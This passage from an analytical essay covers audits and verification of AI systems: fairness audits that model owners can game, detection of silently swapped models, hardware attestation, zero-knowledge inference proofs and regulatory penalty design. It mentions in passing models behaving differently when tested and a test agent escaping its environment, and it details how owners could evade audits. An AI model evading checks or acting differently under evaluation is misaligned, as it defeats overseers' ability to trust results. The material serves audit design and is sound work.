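where the owner changes *m* of *n* answers, the auditor has *k* canaries, and *q* is the chance that the owner can't tell a canary from an ordinary query. With 20 changes among 400 answers, five canaries and *q* = 0.8, each canary has a 0.8 × 20/400 = 4% chance of exposing the owner. All five fail to do so with probability 0.96<sup>5</sup>, or about 82%, so the auditor catches the owner only about 18% of the time.

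The formula assumes that any mismatch on a canary is a sign of cheating. Whether that's true depends on where the known answer came from. Godinot and colleagues suggest paying people to label the canaries or sending the same queries to the owner's public service. Human labels give the correct answer, which an honest model may not give. A model that is right 95% of the time would get at least one of five such canaries wrong in 23% of audits without any manipulation.

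Answers from the public service avoid this problem, as long as the owner hasn't updated the model in the meantime. But the owner may log the queries it receives, and could recognise a canary when the same query turns up in the audit. The auditor could get round this by drawing the whole audit set from past applicants and having a few of them secretly share their decision letters. The owner would know every past decision but not which applicants had shared their letters.

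### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues propose making the owner answer many more queries than the auditor will read:

1. The owner and the auditor agree on a large list of candidate queries, for example 2,000 applicants.
2. The owner answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a kind of fingerprint that prevents it from changing the answers later.
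3. The auditor picks 400 at random and retrieves only those answers, without the owner learning which ones they are.

The last step uses private information retrieval. To read one answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers that are all zero except for a 1 at the position it wants. The owner's server multiplies each answer by the matching number and adds up the results. Every other answer is multiplied by zero, so the total is the answer the auditor wanted. Because the numbers stay encrypted throughout, the list doesn't reveal to the owner which answer the auditor is reading, and only the auditor can decrypt the total. For a file of 128 KiB, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers, a retrieval takes about a millisecond.

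The auditor could instead read all 2,000 answers, but it would then learn more about a model that may be a trade secret. Reading everything would also make cheating less risky. An owner that knew the auditor would read every answer could change exactly 100 of them, the same 5% as before. With a hidden selection, the 400 answers that the auditor reads might show a larger gap than the full list does, so an owner that wants to be fairly sure of passing must change more than 100.

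Godinot and colleagues derive a number of changes that gives the owner a 95% chance of passing. The formula gives about 310 here, and five canaries would then catch the owner about 48% of the time. But fewer changes might be enough, because the inequality behind the formula is cautious and adds a safety margin of 21 points to the 10 that the owner has to hide. The result also doesn't apply when the tolerance is smaller than the margin, as it is in this example. Making 310 changes would raise group B's approval rate to 71% and create an 11-point gap in the other direction, which exceeds the 10-point tolerance.

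The usual normal approximation gives a more realistic figure. The difference between the gap among the 400 and the gap among the 2,000 has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. An owner that wants a 95% chance of passing needs a margin of 1.645 times that, or about 7.4 points. It must then make about 174 changes, and five canaries would expose it about 30% of the time.

| Audit | Answers changed | Share changed | Detection with 5 canaries | With 20 | With 50 |
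|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 queries | 20 | 5% | 18% | 56% | 87% |
| Hidden selection, normal approximation | 174 of 2,000 | 8.7% | 30% | 76% | 97% |
| Hidden selection, published bound | 310 of 2,000 | 15.5% | 48% | 93% | Over 99% |

Adding canaries helps more than hiding the selection. Even by the published bound, an ordinary audit with 20 canaries catches the owner more often than an audit with five and a hidden selection. Godinot and colleagues consider extra canaries often impractical or too costly, which is probably true if each one needs a separate source.

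The owner could also change fewer answers and accept a higher risk of failing the audit. With 100 changes, it would bring the gap in the full list down to exactly 10 points and pass about half the time, with the same 18% risk of being caught through the canaries as in the ordinary audit. The owner's chance of both passing and avoiding the canaries is 82% in the ordinary audit. With the hidden selection, the owner's best choice is about 175 changes, which gives it a 66% chance. That is a useful reduction for very little computing, but an owner willing to cheat would still succeed most of the time.

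### The results on real data

Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to three real datasets: credit card customers who might default, defendants who might reoffend (the COMPAS data, from a tool used in US courts), and hate speech on Twitter. They assumed the owner wanted to hide half the true gap and the auditor read half the candidate list. The detection figures below are for 50 canaries.

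| Data and groups compared | True gap, in points | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden selection | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 2.8 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, education | 4.4 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit, age | 2.7 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
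| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The method barely helps with the hate speech data. The gap there is tiny and the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the candidates, so the owner has to change just 26 of 36,450 answers. The auditor would need about 1,200 canaries for an even chance of catching the changes, although the owner would be hiding only 0.4 points.

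The improvement in the other rows is also less certain than it looks. Godinot and colleagues assumed that the owner would erase the whole gap wherever the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, which by the published figures is the case in all seven rows. The table therefore compares an owner that erases half the gap in an ordinary audit with one that erases all of it when the selection is hidden, which is why the share of changed answers doubles. A less cautious owner would change fewer answers. For race in the COMPAS data, the normal approximation gives about 94 changes instead of 156, and a detection probability of 75% instead of 90%, only modestly better than the ordinary audit's 68%.

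The method works better if auditors select equal numbers from each group and insist on a candidate list that resembles the system's real users. If the list leaves out the people whom the system treats worst, the owner can pass the audit without cheating and still discriminate against them. Encrypting the queries so that the owner's model can process them without the owner reading them would remove the need for a list, but this still takes too much computation for most uses. Like other defences of this kind, the hidden selection assumes an honest auditor, as *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out. It fails if the auditor tells the owner which answers it will read.

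### What the auditor knows and the owner doesn't

An auditor without canaries can still check whether the answers look plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied an auditor that has its own labelled examples and checks whether the answers are fair and about as accurate as an honest system's would be. An owner that changes answers to close a fairness gap will usually make some of them wrong, which raises the system's error rate.

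This works only if the auditor keeps its expectations private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an owner that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. The audit makes sense only if at least one set of answers is both fair and plausible, and an owner that knows both conditions can find and submit such a set. Relying on a well-known public dataset therefore gives the auditor no protection.

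An owner can still cheat when the labels are private, because honest systems differ in accuracy. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 labelled queries, 500 for each group, and honest models get between 10% and 20% of them wrong. To avoid accusing honest owners, the auditor has to accept up to 200 errors. An owner whose model makes 100 errors can then change 100 correct answers in one group, which moves that group's approval rate by 20 percentage points.

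Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found gaps of a similar size in experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities. Owners could hide differences of 10 to 20 points, which in most cases was enough to conceal the original unfairness completely. They did this by applying standard methods for making a model fairer only to the answers that the auditor would see.

The researchers then increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. When the task was to detect whether somebody was smiling, the amount of unfairness an owner could hide shrank towards zero. Good models agree on most answers to this easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job, owners could still hide some unfairness however many queries the auditor used. Many of the decisions that regulators most want to audit, such as lending and hiring, are probably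 closer to the harder tasks.

### Why flexible models are hard to pin down

An owner can also behave honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. The auditor could check for this by repeating its old questions, so a careful owner would switch to a model that answers those questions the same way but others differently. In principle, an auditor could prevent this by choosing questions for which any model matching the recorded answers must have nearly the same gap.

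Choosing audit questions carefully can work for simple models. If a lender approves everyone above some income, a few questions near the cut-off show how it treats everybody else. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this approach fails for models flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. With such a model, an answer about one applicant gives no information about any other, so no choice of questions does better than random sampling.

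Their formula shows how little a sample can guarantee. Suppose the auditor has queried the model on 10% of each group. In either group, the other 90% could all be approvals or all refusals. Two models that both match the recorded answers could therefore have gaps that differ by as much as 90 + 90 = 180 points, out of a possible 200. To reduce this range to 10 points, the auditor would have to query the model on 95% of each group.

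This is a worst case, because few lenders would want to approve or refuse an entire group. The researchers extended the result to models that fit the audited answers perfectly and still generalise well, which many modern models can do. They also tested four common types of model on three datasets, auditing 10% of each. More flexible models allowed more manipulation. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models came close to the maximum of 200 points, while the effect on the COMPAS data was much smaller.

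A random sample still gives a good estimate of how a system treats people at the time of the audit, provided the answers are genuine. But these results show that questions alone can't guarantee how the system will behave later, so the auditor has to repeat the test, get more than black-box access, or find another way to confirm that the owner is still running the same model.

### Comparing the answers of the tested and the served model

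When Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4 to a leaderboard, outsiders could download the public version and compare the two. But most leading models run only on their owners' servers, so customers and auditors see just the answers. An owner, or a reseller in between, could pass the test with one model and then serve a cheaper one.

The cheapest check is to send both models the same prompts and compare their outputs statistically. A single answer shows little because language models choose their words partly at random, but a few hundred can reveal a difference between the models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier research that found a third of services claiming to offer Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. Some may have used compressed versions to save money and not considered this a substitution.

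Two honest companies can also get slightly different answers from the same model if they run it with different hardware and settings. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that the configuration behind a service can drift and rotate between many states, even though the provider regards it as the same model throughout. A difference in outputs is therefore a reason to ask the owner what changed, but it doesn't prove deceit.

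*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for these harmless differences. It first adjusts for how random a service's answers are overall, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely under the reference model and compares that count with the counts from a range of legitimate setups. The method met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest services in the test. It also detected cases in which a different model answered 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests that cost cents in total.

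With 300 requests and 10% substitution, about 30 answers come from the wrong model. At 1%, only about three do, and they are much easier to miss. The method also scores the answers on the auditor's own computers, so the auditor needs a copy of the reference model, which is simple to get for an open-weight model but not for a closed one. For a closed model, the auditor can save a large set of answers during the official test and compare them with answers collected later through ordinary customer accounts. The accounts should not be traceable to the auditor, since an owner that recognises them could send the auditor's requests to the tested model and everyone else's to the cheaper one.

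### Hardware that signs what it ran

Secure hardware gives stronger evidence at a low cost. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the operating system cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The checker sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so the owner can't reuse an old report. The checker compares the fingerprint with the one recorded during the audit.

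Nvidia now offers this protection on its AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it covers the several connected chips that large models need and encrypts the traffic between them. According to a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the overhead is below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. With overhead this low, an owner could run such hardware all the time. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists projects that already use secure hardware to certify the results of fairness and safety tests.

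The main weakness is physical access. Manufacturers have kept the overhead low partly by giving up protection against physical tampering, and in an audit, the system's owner may have the machine in its own building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* advises checking the physical setting separately, for example by considering whether an independent cloud company holds the hardware and how well that company guards it.

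The signature also covers only what the chip measured. If the fingerprint covers the program but not the model's weights, the owner could load different weights into the same program, unless the program checks them. A signed report from one machine doesn't prove that customers' requests go there, so each customer's connection has to end inside the secure environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the hardware design, the list of approved fingerprints and the manufacturer's signing system.

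### Proving which model wrote an answer

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It shows cryptographically that a claim is true and reveals nothing else, so an owner can prove that a particular model produced an answer without disclosing the model's weights. The owner publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that commits the owner to specific weights. For each answer, the owner proves that running those weights on the customer's prompt gives that answer.

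To build the proof, the owner rewrites the model's calculation as an enormous set of equations between whole numbers. The checker can't verify them by redoing the calculation, because it doesn't have the weights and the work would take too much computation. The proof therefore combines the equations using random numbers that the owner can't predict. If any equation is false, the combined result will almost certainly be wrong. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. It also needs a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for.

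The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed close to 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that a previous system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) with the same model. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

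Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents another prover from the same month, which makes different compromises.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing cost, compared with running the model | About 72 times, or 94 under heavy load | 41 to 50 times |
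| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random choice of words | No | Yes |

The cost multiples aren't directly comparable, because each project used its own baseline. Sable's 4,096-token proof takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits audits of open-weight models, or audits by someone the owner trusts with some of this information.

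Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while commercial services normally use rounded decimals. The rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server is handling, which makes an exact proof impractical. Solberg reports that, at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts, FlashProve's version of the model ranks a different next token first than the ordinary version does. If these disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in 1,000 tries.

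Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the preferred token of the proved whole-number version at every position, although nobody had substituted another model. An owner that wanted to offer such proofs would have to serve that version to its customers or accept a looser check that allows some deviations and gives less assurance. FlashProve's main benchmark also proved only one generated token per request. Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

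Other researchers are trying to avoid these compromises. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove ordinary replies without changing how a company serves its model. But a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of chip time, and part of the argument that the proof reveals nothing is unfinished. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that requires less computation. The owner commits to every intermediate value, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. A full proof for a similar model took 388 seconds with an older system. But this spot check is much weaker evidence than a full proof, because a change elsewhere in the calculation could go undetected.

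Even a perfect proof identifies only the model, and the same model may behave differently when a question looks like a test.

An auditor can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. If a proof takes 72 times as much computation as the answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds about 7% to the total. If the owner uses a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, proofs of 50 randomly chosen answers would expose it more than 99% of the time. The owner would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked, since otherwise it could use the approved model just for those. For now, this would work only for short exchanges with a model that runs on whole-number arithmetic. An auditor of an ordinary commercial service would do better to ask for secure hardware in a building that the owner doesn't control, and to compare outputs from anonymous accounts as a cheap extra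 check.

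## Setting inspection rates, penalties and rewards

Regulators can't run all these checks on every report and system, but they don't have to, as long as lying isn't worth the risk of getting caught.

Suppose a lie gains a company *V* if it succeeds and costs it *L* if somebody finds out, which happens with probability *p*. On average the lie brings in (1 − *p*)*V* and costs *pL*, so honesty pays when

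*pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*V*.

If *p* is 25%, the penalty has to be at least three times the gain from a lie to deter it. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for a false statement, deters lies worth up to about $333,000. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion is therefore $1.5 billion, which is enough to deter lies worth up to $500 million.

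| Chance of detection | Penalty needed per $1 of gain | Largest gain a $1 million fine deters | Largest gain a $1.5 billion fine deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 | $1 million | $1.5 billion |
| 25% | $3 | $333,000 | $500 million |
| 10% | $9 | $111,000 | $167 million |
| 5% | $19 | $53,000 | $79 million |
| 1% | $99 | $10,000 | $15 million |

These are maximum fines, but a company will care about the fine it expects to pay. The formula also assumes that a company loses its gain when the lie is discovered. If it keeps the gain, such as contracts it won with a false test score, the condition becomes *pL* ≥ *V*, and when *p* is 25% the penalty has to be at least four times the gain.

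Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, add the cost of preparing each version of a report. A lie that requires forged logs is less attractive than one that only requires leaving out a sentence. (Their printed inequality has the two preparation costs the wrong way round, though the payoffs it starts from are right.)

### Only the extra loss deters lying

The fine is often the smallest part of what a company loses. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines, which was little compared with the loss of its driverless permits and the cost of restructuring the company. Executives may fear prison or the end of their careers more than any fine their employer pays.

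Some of those losses would have followed from the crash even if Cruise had reported it perfectly, so they don't deter lying. Suppose an incident will cost a company $100 million in suspended permits and lost customers once people know about it. If exposure of a cover-up brings only the same $100 million loss, the company risks nothing by hiding the incident and saves $100 million if it isn't caught. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty for the concealment itself has to be at least $300 million to cancel out the expected gain.

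A regulator that treats incidents more harshly therefore makes hiding them more tempting, unless it also raises the penalty for hiding them. In this example, that penalty would have to rise by three times as much. If it were capped at $1 million with $100 million at stake, the chance of detection would have to be about 99% to deter hiding.

### Random and targeted inspections

The chance of detection, *p*, is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspection finds the lie. If a regulator inspects half of all reports and finds half of the lies in them, *p* is 25%.

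Targeted inspections find more manipulated reports at first than random ones do. In the earlier example, a check flagged 40 of the 50 manipulated reports among 1,000, along with 95 honest ones. A regulator with time for 100 inspections would find about 30 manipulated reports if it chose at random from the 135 flagged reports, but only about five if it chose at random from all 1,000.

The advantage of inspecting flagged reports fades as companies learn what gets a report flagged. If a regulator investigates only late or incomplete reports, companies will learn to submit false reports that are complete and on time. Once they have all learned this, 100 inspections of flagged reports will find nothing, and complete, punctual false reports will carry no risk. Meta's staff similarly adapted to Japanese regulators' searches for scam ads.

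Splitting the inspections is safer. With 70 targeted and 30 random inspections, the regulator would at first still find about 21 manipulated reports among the flagged ones, and every report would have at least a 3% chance of inspection. On its own, a 3% chance would require a penalty about 32 times the gain to deter lying. But a company that lies in ten reports has a 26% chance that the random draw will pick at least one of them, and a regulator that catches one lie can reopen the company's old reports. The random inspections also show how much manipulation the flags miss.

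A regulator can also inspect more often when a company has more to gain from manipulating its reports, such as just before a major product launch. A launch is harder to disguise than suspicious details in a report, which the company can edit before filing. The regulator can announce the inspection rate as long as it chooses which reports to inspect after companies have filed them.

An inspection can cover a few randomly chosen claims instead of all of them. Bańka and Chudziak tried this with two AI agents, a trader seeking approval for its trades and a risk manager that could check some of the trader's four types of claim. The manager approved few bad trades at every level of checking, even when it checked very little. This suggests that small checks may be enough, but it is weak evidence about deterrence because the trader may not have been much inclined to lie.

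Successful random inspections can be hard to defend in a budget meeting. If they deter everybody from lying, inspectors find nothing and the programme looks like a waste of money. If the regulator then stops inspecting, the incentive to lie returns. A law that sets a minimum inspection rate makes it harder to cut the programme for this reason.

### A discount for confessing

Companies that confess to violations save the regulator the work of detecting them. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that regulators can encourage confession without weakening deterrence by charging those who confess slightly less than the penalty that silent offenders can expect on average.

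Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have broken a safety rule. The regulator investigates 250 of the 1,000 at random, always finds a breach if there is one, and fines each violator it catches $4 million. A violator that stays silent faces an expected fine of 25% × $4 million = $1 million. If the regulator lets violators pay $990,000 instead by confessing before it investigates, all 100 should confess.

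| | No discount | $990,000 for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches the regulator learns about | 25 | 100 |
| Investigations needed | 250 | 225 |
| Total fines | $100 million | $99 million |
| Average cost of a breach to a company | $1 million | $990,000 |

The regulator learns about four times as many breaches, and breaking the rule costs a company only 1% less than before. Kaplow and Shavell also note the benefit of replacing a gamble with a certain fine. A company that dislikes risk might even pay a little more than $1 million to be sure of what it owes.

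The regulator has to keep investigating companies that don't confess. If it cuts back until the chance of detection is 10%, staying silent costs a company $400,000 on average, and nobody will pay $990,000 to confess. It should also offer the discount only to companies that come forward before an investigator or journalist contacts them, since otherwise they can wait to see whether anyone suspects them.

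The offer works less well when companies face different chances of getting caught. Suppose half of the offenders have a 40% chance and the other half have a 10% chance. A company that stays silent pays $1.6 million on average in the first group and $400,000 in the second, so only the first group accepts the offer, and the regulator hears about the breaches it was most likely to find anyway. It could get everyone to confess by lowering the penalty for confessing to $390,000, but that would cut the first group's expected penalty by about three quarters.

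Lawsuits can also outweigh the discount. If a breach will lead to $2 million in damages once it is public, a company that confesses pays $2 million even if the regulator waives the fine. With a 25% chance of being caught and a $4 million fine, silence has an expected cost of 25% × ($4 million + $2 million) = $1.5 million. The regulator would have to raise the fine for silence to at least $6 million, or keep the confession confidential, to make confessing no more expensive than staying silent.

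### Immunity for pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for US aviation staff, goes further and waives the penalty entirely. It began after an airliner crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control in December 1974 and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other pilots.

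The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still investigates violations, but it waives the penalty for someone who has reported the event to NASA if all of these are true, according to NASA's summary of the rules:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unfit to hold a licence.
- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the past five years.
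- The person sent the report within 10 days.

The 10-day deadline can also run from the date when the person "became aware or should have been aware" of the violation, according to NASA slides (2021). The words "should have been" leave less room for delay than California's rule, which allows 15 days from "discovering" an AI incident. According to *NASA ASRS reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the waiver cancels the penalty but not the finding of a violation, so a pilot who offends again within five years can't use it. NASA passes on any report of an accident or a crime with the reporter's name attached.

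The system received 16,000 reports within three years of opening in 1976, and NASA says it now usually gets more than 10,000 a month. It's harder to tell how much of this is due to immunity. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, notes that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA, and treats this as apparent support for the waiver. The rise is better evidence for having an independent body receive reports than for immunity, because the waiver wasn't new. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* records that the FAA's own programme, which had run for the year before, already offered one to people who reported and to others involved. The main change in 1976 was that NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, received the reports and removed the names.

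Eisenbraun's other historical example is weaker still. He writes that the FAA ended immunity in an earlier near-collision reporting scheme after about a year and that reports then fell dramatically. The FAA's notice, *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), shows that the immunity policy lasted from 1968 to the end of 1971. According to the agency's official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the FAA ended the policy because later reports had only confirmed what it learned in the first year. Reports may still have fallen afterwards, but Eisenbraun's source for the fall is testimony from people who wanted to keep immunity in the later system.

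A more recent change fits Eisenbraun's argument, though it is also hard to interpret. Reported failures to keep aircraft far enough apart rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in a year after the FAA stopped punishing staff who reported them, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The share of high-risk cases fell, as one would expect if staff had started to report minor ones. But some sites had also begun reporting automatically, so the waiver can't account for the whole increase.

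### The objection that immunity excuses harm

In 1979 Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. One person's report protected everybody involved in an incident, even if the FAA had found out about it independently. Bond said this had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

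Congressman John Burton replied that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed, and another 40% because of other faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. If he was right, immunity alone had blocked only about 37 cases in two years. The airline's blank forms were also less damning than they seemed, because pilots who file after every doubtful event to protect themselves are also reporting the near misses that the system exists to collect.

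The two sides compromised. From July 1979, the waiver covered only the person who filed the report and excluded previous offenders, and the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. People kept filing reports, so a fairly narrow waiver seems to be enough, although increased air traffic and easier filing may also explain why reports continued.

Excluding accidents answers much of Bond's objection, because the waiver covers only mistakes that might have hurt someone but didn't. An AI version could waive penalties for a developer whose test agent briefly escaped its environment and still punish one whose agent did serious damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a similar split, with mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary anonymous database, modelled on NASA's, at the US standards agency.

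The comparison has limits. There are many pilots but only a few frontier AI developers, so a detailed report might identify a developer even without naming it. Pilots also fear losing a licence that the FAA controls, while AI engineers are more likely to fear their employer than the regulator.

Someone also has to act on the reports. In January 2025, an airliner and a military helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA already had data on dozens of near misses there, but the data prompted no action, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025).

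### Why failing systems apply for tests

A developer can exploit an evaluation without lying. Suppose passing a test is worth $100 million, each try costs $1 million, and 5% of systems that should fail pass by luck. A developer that knows its system isn't good enough will still apply, because a 5% chance of $100 million is worth $5 million on average. With 20 independent tries, it has a 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64% chance of passing at least once. If it can keep trying until it passes, it will need 20 tries on average and make an average profit of $80 million.

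*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) analyses such a test as a contract between a regulator and an applicant that knows more about its product. An applicant that knows its product is bad will not apply if the chance of passing by luck, multiplied by the value of passing, is no more than the cost of taking the test. Here, that means letting at most 1% of failing systems pass. The conventional 5% standard does not depend on the value of passing.

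Bates and colleagues applied the idea to drug trials, assuming that the trials cost a company $50 million. When the FDA requires two successful trials, a placebo has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of approval. Testing a placebo would lose $44 million on average if approval were worth $10 billion, but would make about $13 million if approval were worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, testing a placebo would make $444 million on average with approval worth $10 billion. Bates and colleagues say the FDA is usually stricter than that, though it approved at least one drug, the Alzheimer's treatment Aduhelm, after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

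A regulator can make the AI test unprofitable for failing systems in several ways. The table assumes that the original test passes 80% of good systems and that random score errors are normally distributed. It excludes the cost of writing extra questions.

| Rule | Failing system's average profit per try | Good systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | $4 million | 80% |
| Pass only 1% of failing systems | $0 | 56% |
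| The same, with 62% more questions | $0 | 80% |
| Add a $4 million fee | $0 | 80% |
| Allow only one attempt | $4 million | 80% |

If only the threshold is made stricter, many more good systems fail, but a longer test solves this. Lengthening the test is probably the best remedy for most AI tests, because extra questions for an AI model are often cheap, unlike extra patients in a drug trial.

A fee keeps out small developers as well as bad ones. Even with a good system, a start-up won't pay $5 million to take a test if passing is worth only $2 million to it. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies a menu of contracts, each with its own threshold, cost and reward. For example, the start-up could pay $100,000 for a licence worth $2 million under the 5% threshold, while a large developer pays $1 million for one worth $100 million under the 1% threshold.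 A developer with a failing system would break even on average under either contract.

Limiting attempts to one cuts the chance of a lucky pass from 64% to 5% but doesn't discourage anyone from applying, since a single attempt is still worth its cost. Limits matter most when repeat attempts are cheap. If the first attempt costs $1 million and each rerun costs $50,000, a rerun is worth paying for unless the chance of a lucky pass is below 0.05%. Limits also cover only official attempts. A developer that has rehearsed on similar questions with 27 private variants, as Meta did before Llama 4, may not need a second official attempt.

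### Paying by the strength of the evidence

The regulator can offer a larger licence for a stronger result, instead of a single all-or-nothing pass. Suppose 5% of failing systems get at least a "good" result, including 1% that get an "excellent" one. A good result could earn permission to sell to a few customers, worth $10 million, and an excellent one could earn wider permission, worth $60 million. A failing system would then earn 4% × $10 million + 1% × $60 million = $1 million on average, exactly the cost of trying. At the pass rates in the table, a good system would earn about $36 million. Bates and colleagues prove that when a regulator doesn't know how many applicants are bad, the contracts that protect it best in the worst case are exactly those that give a failing applicant no profit on average.

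Applicants can still gain an advantage by choosing when to stop testing, for example as soon as a lucky streak takes them past the passing threshold. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts that remove this advantage. The regulator keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. The score rises after results more typical of a good system and falls after results more typical of a failing one. The regulator constructs the score so that a failing system's average never exceeds 1, no matter when the applicant stops. A failing system therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

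The regulator can then offer $10 million worth of market access at a score of 20 and a further $50 million at 100. A failing applicant can expect at most $10 million/20 + $50 million/100 = $1 million, however long it keeps testing. The method assumes a single entry cost followed by free testing, which fits AI models better than drugs. Chugg and colleagues also cite Velasevic and colleagues, who use similar tests in contracts that protect customers of AI services from a provider that secretly switches them to a worse model.

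All these contracts deter only developers that know their system is bad. A developer that sincerely overrates its system will still apply. Some developers with good systems may also stay away if they dislike risk, a problem that *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) examines. The regulator also has to know how often bad systems pass. A system passes a test of dangerous abilities when the test finds none, and nobody may know how often the test misses them, particularly if the developer controls how hard the testers can push the model.

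### When higher fines backfire

Nobody knows *p*, so the honesty condition is less precise than it looks. The best-known estimate, about one third, comes from securities fraud. If a regulator sets fines assuming it catches 25% of lies, but companies believe it catches 10%, the largest gain from lying that the fines can outweigh will be only a third of what the regulator intended. Publicising the lies it catches can help, because deterrence depends on how likely companies think they are to be caught.

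Raising fines can also lower *p*, because companies will spend more on concealment. Arun Malik found in 1990 that the highest possible fine is not always the best one for this reason. Suppose a lie is worth $10 million to a company and the chance of detection is 25%. The company can cut that chance to 5% by spending $5 million on concealment, for example by moving awkward discussions to phone calls and deleting its logs early. Without concealment, a $50 million fine would make the lie unprofitable, because the expected fine is $12.5 million. With concealment, the expected fine falls to $2.5 million, so the total expected cost is $7.5 million and the lie is still profitable.

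| Fine | Average profit from lying openly | Average profit from lying with concealment | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5 million | $4 million | Lies openly |
| $40 million | −$2.5 million | $2.5 million | Lies and conceals |
| $100 million | −$5 million − $12.5 million = −$17.5 million | −$0.5 million | Tells the truth |

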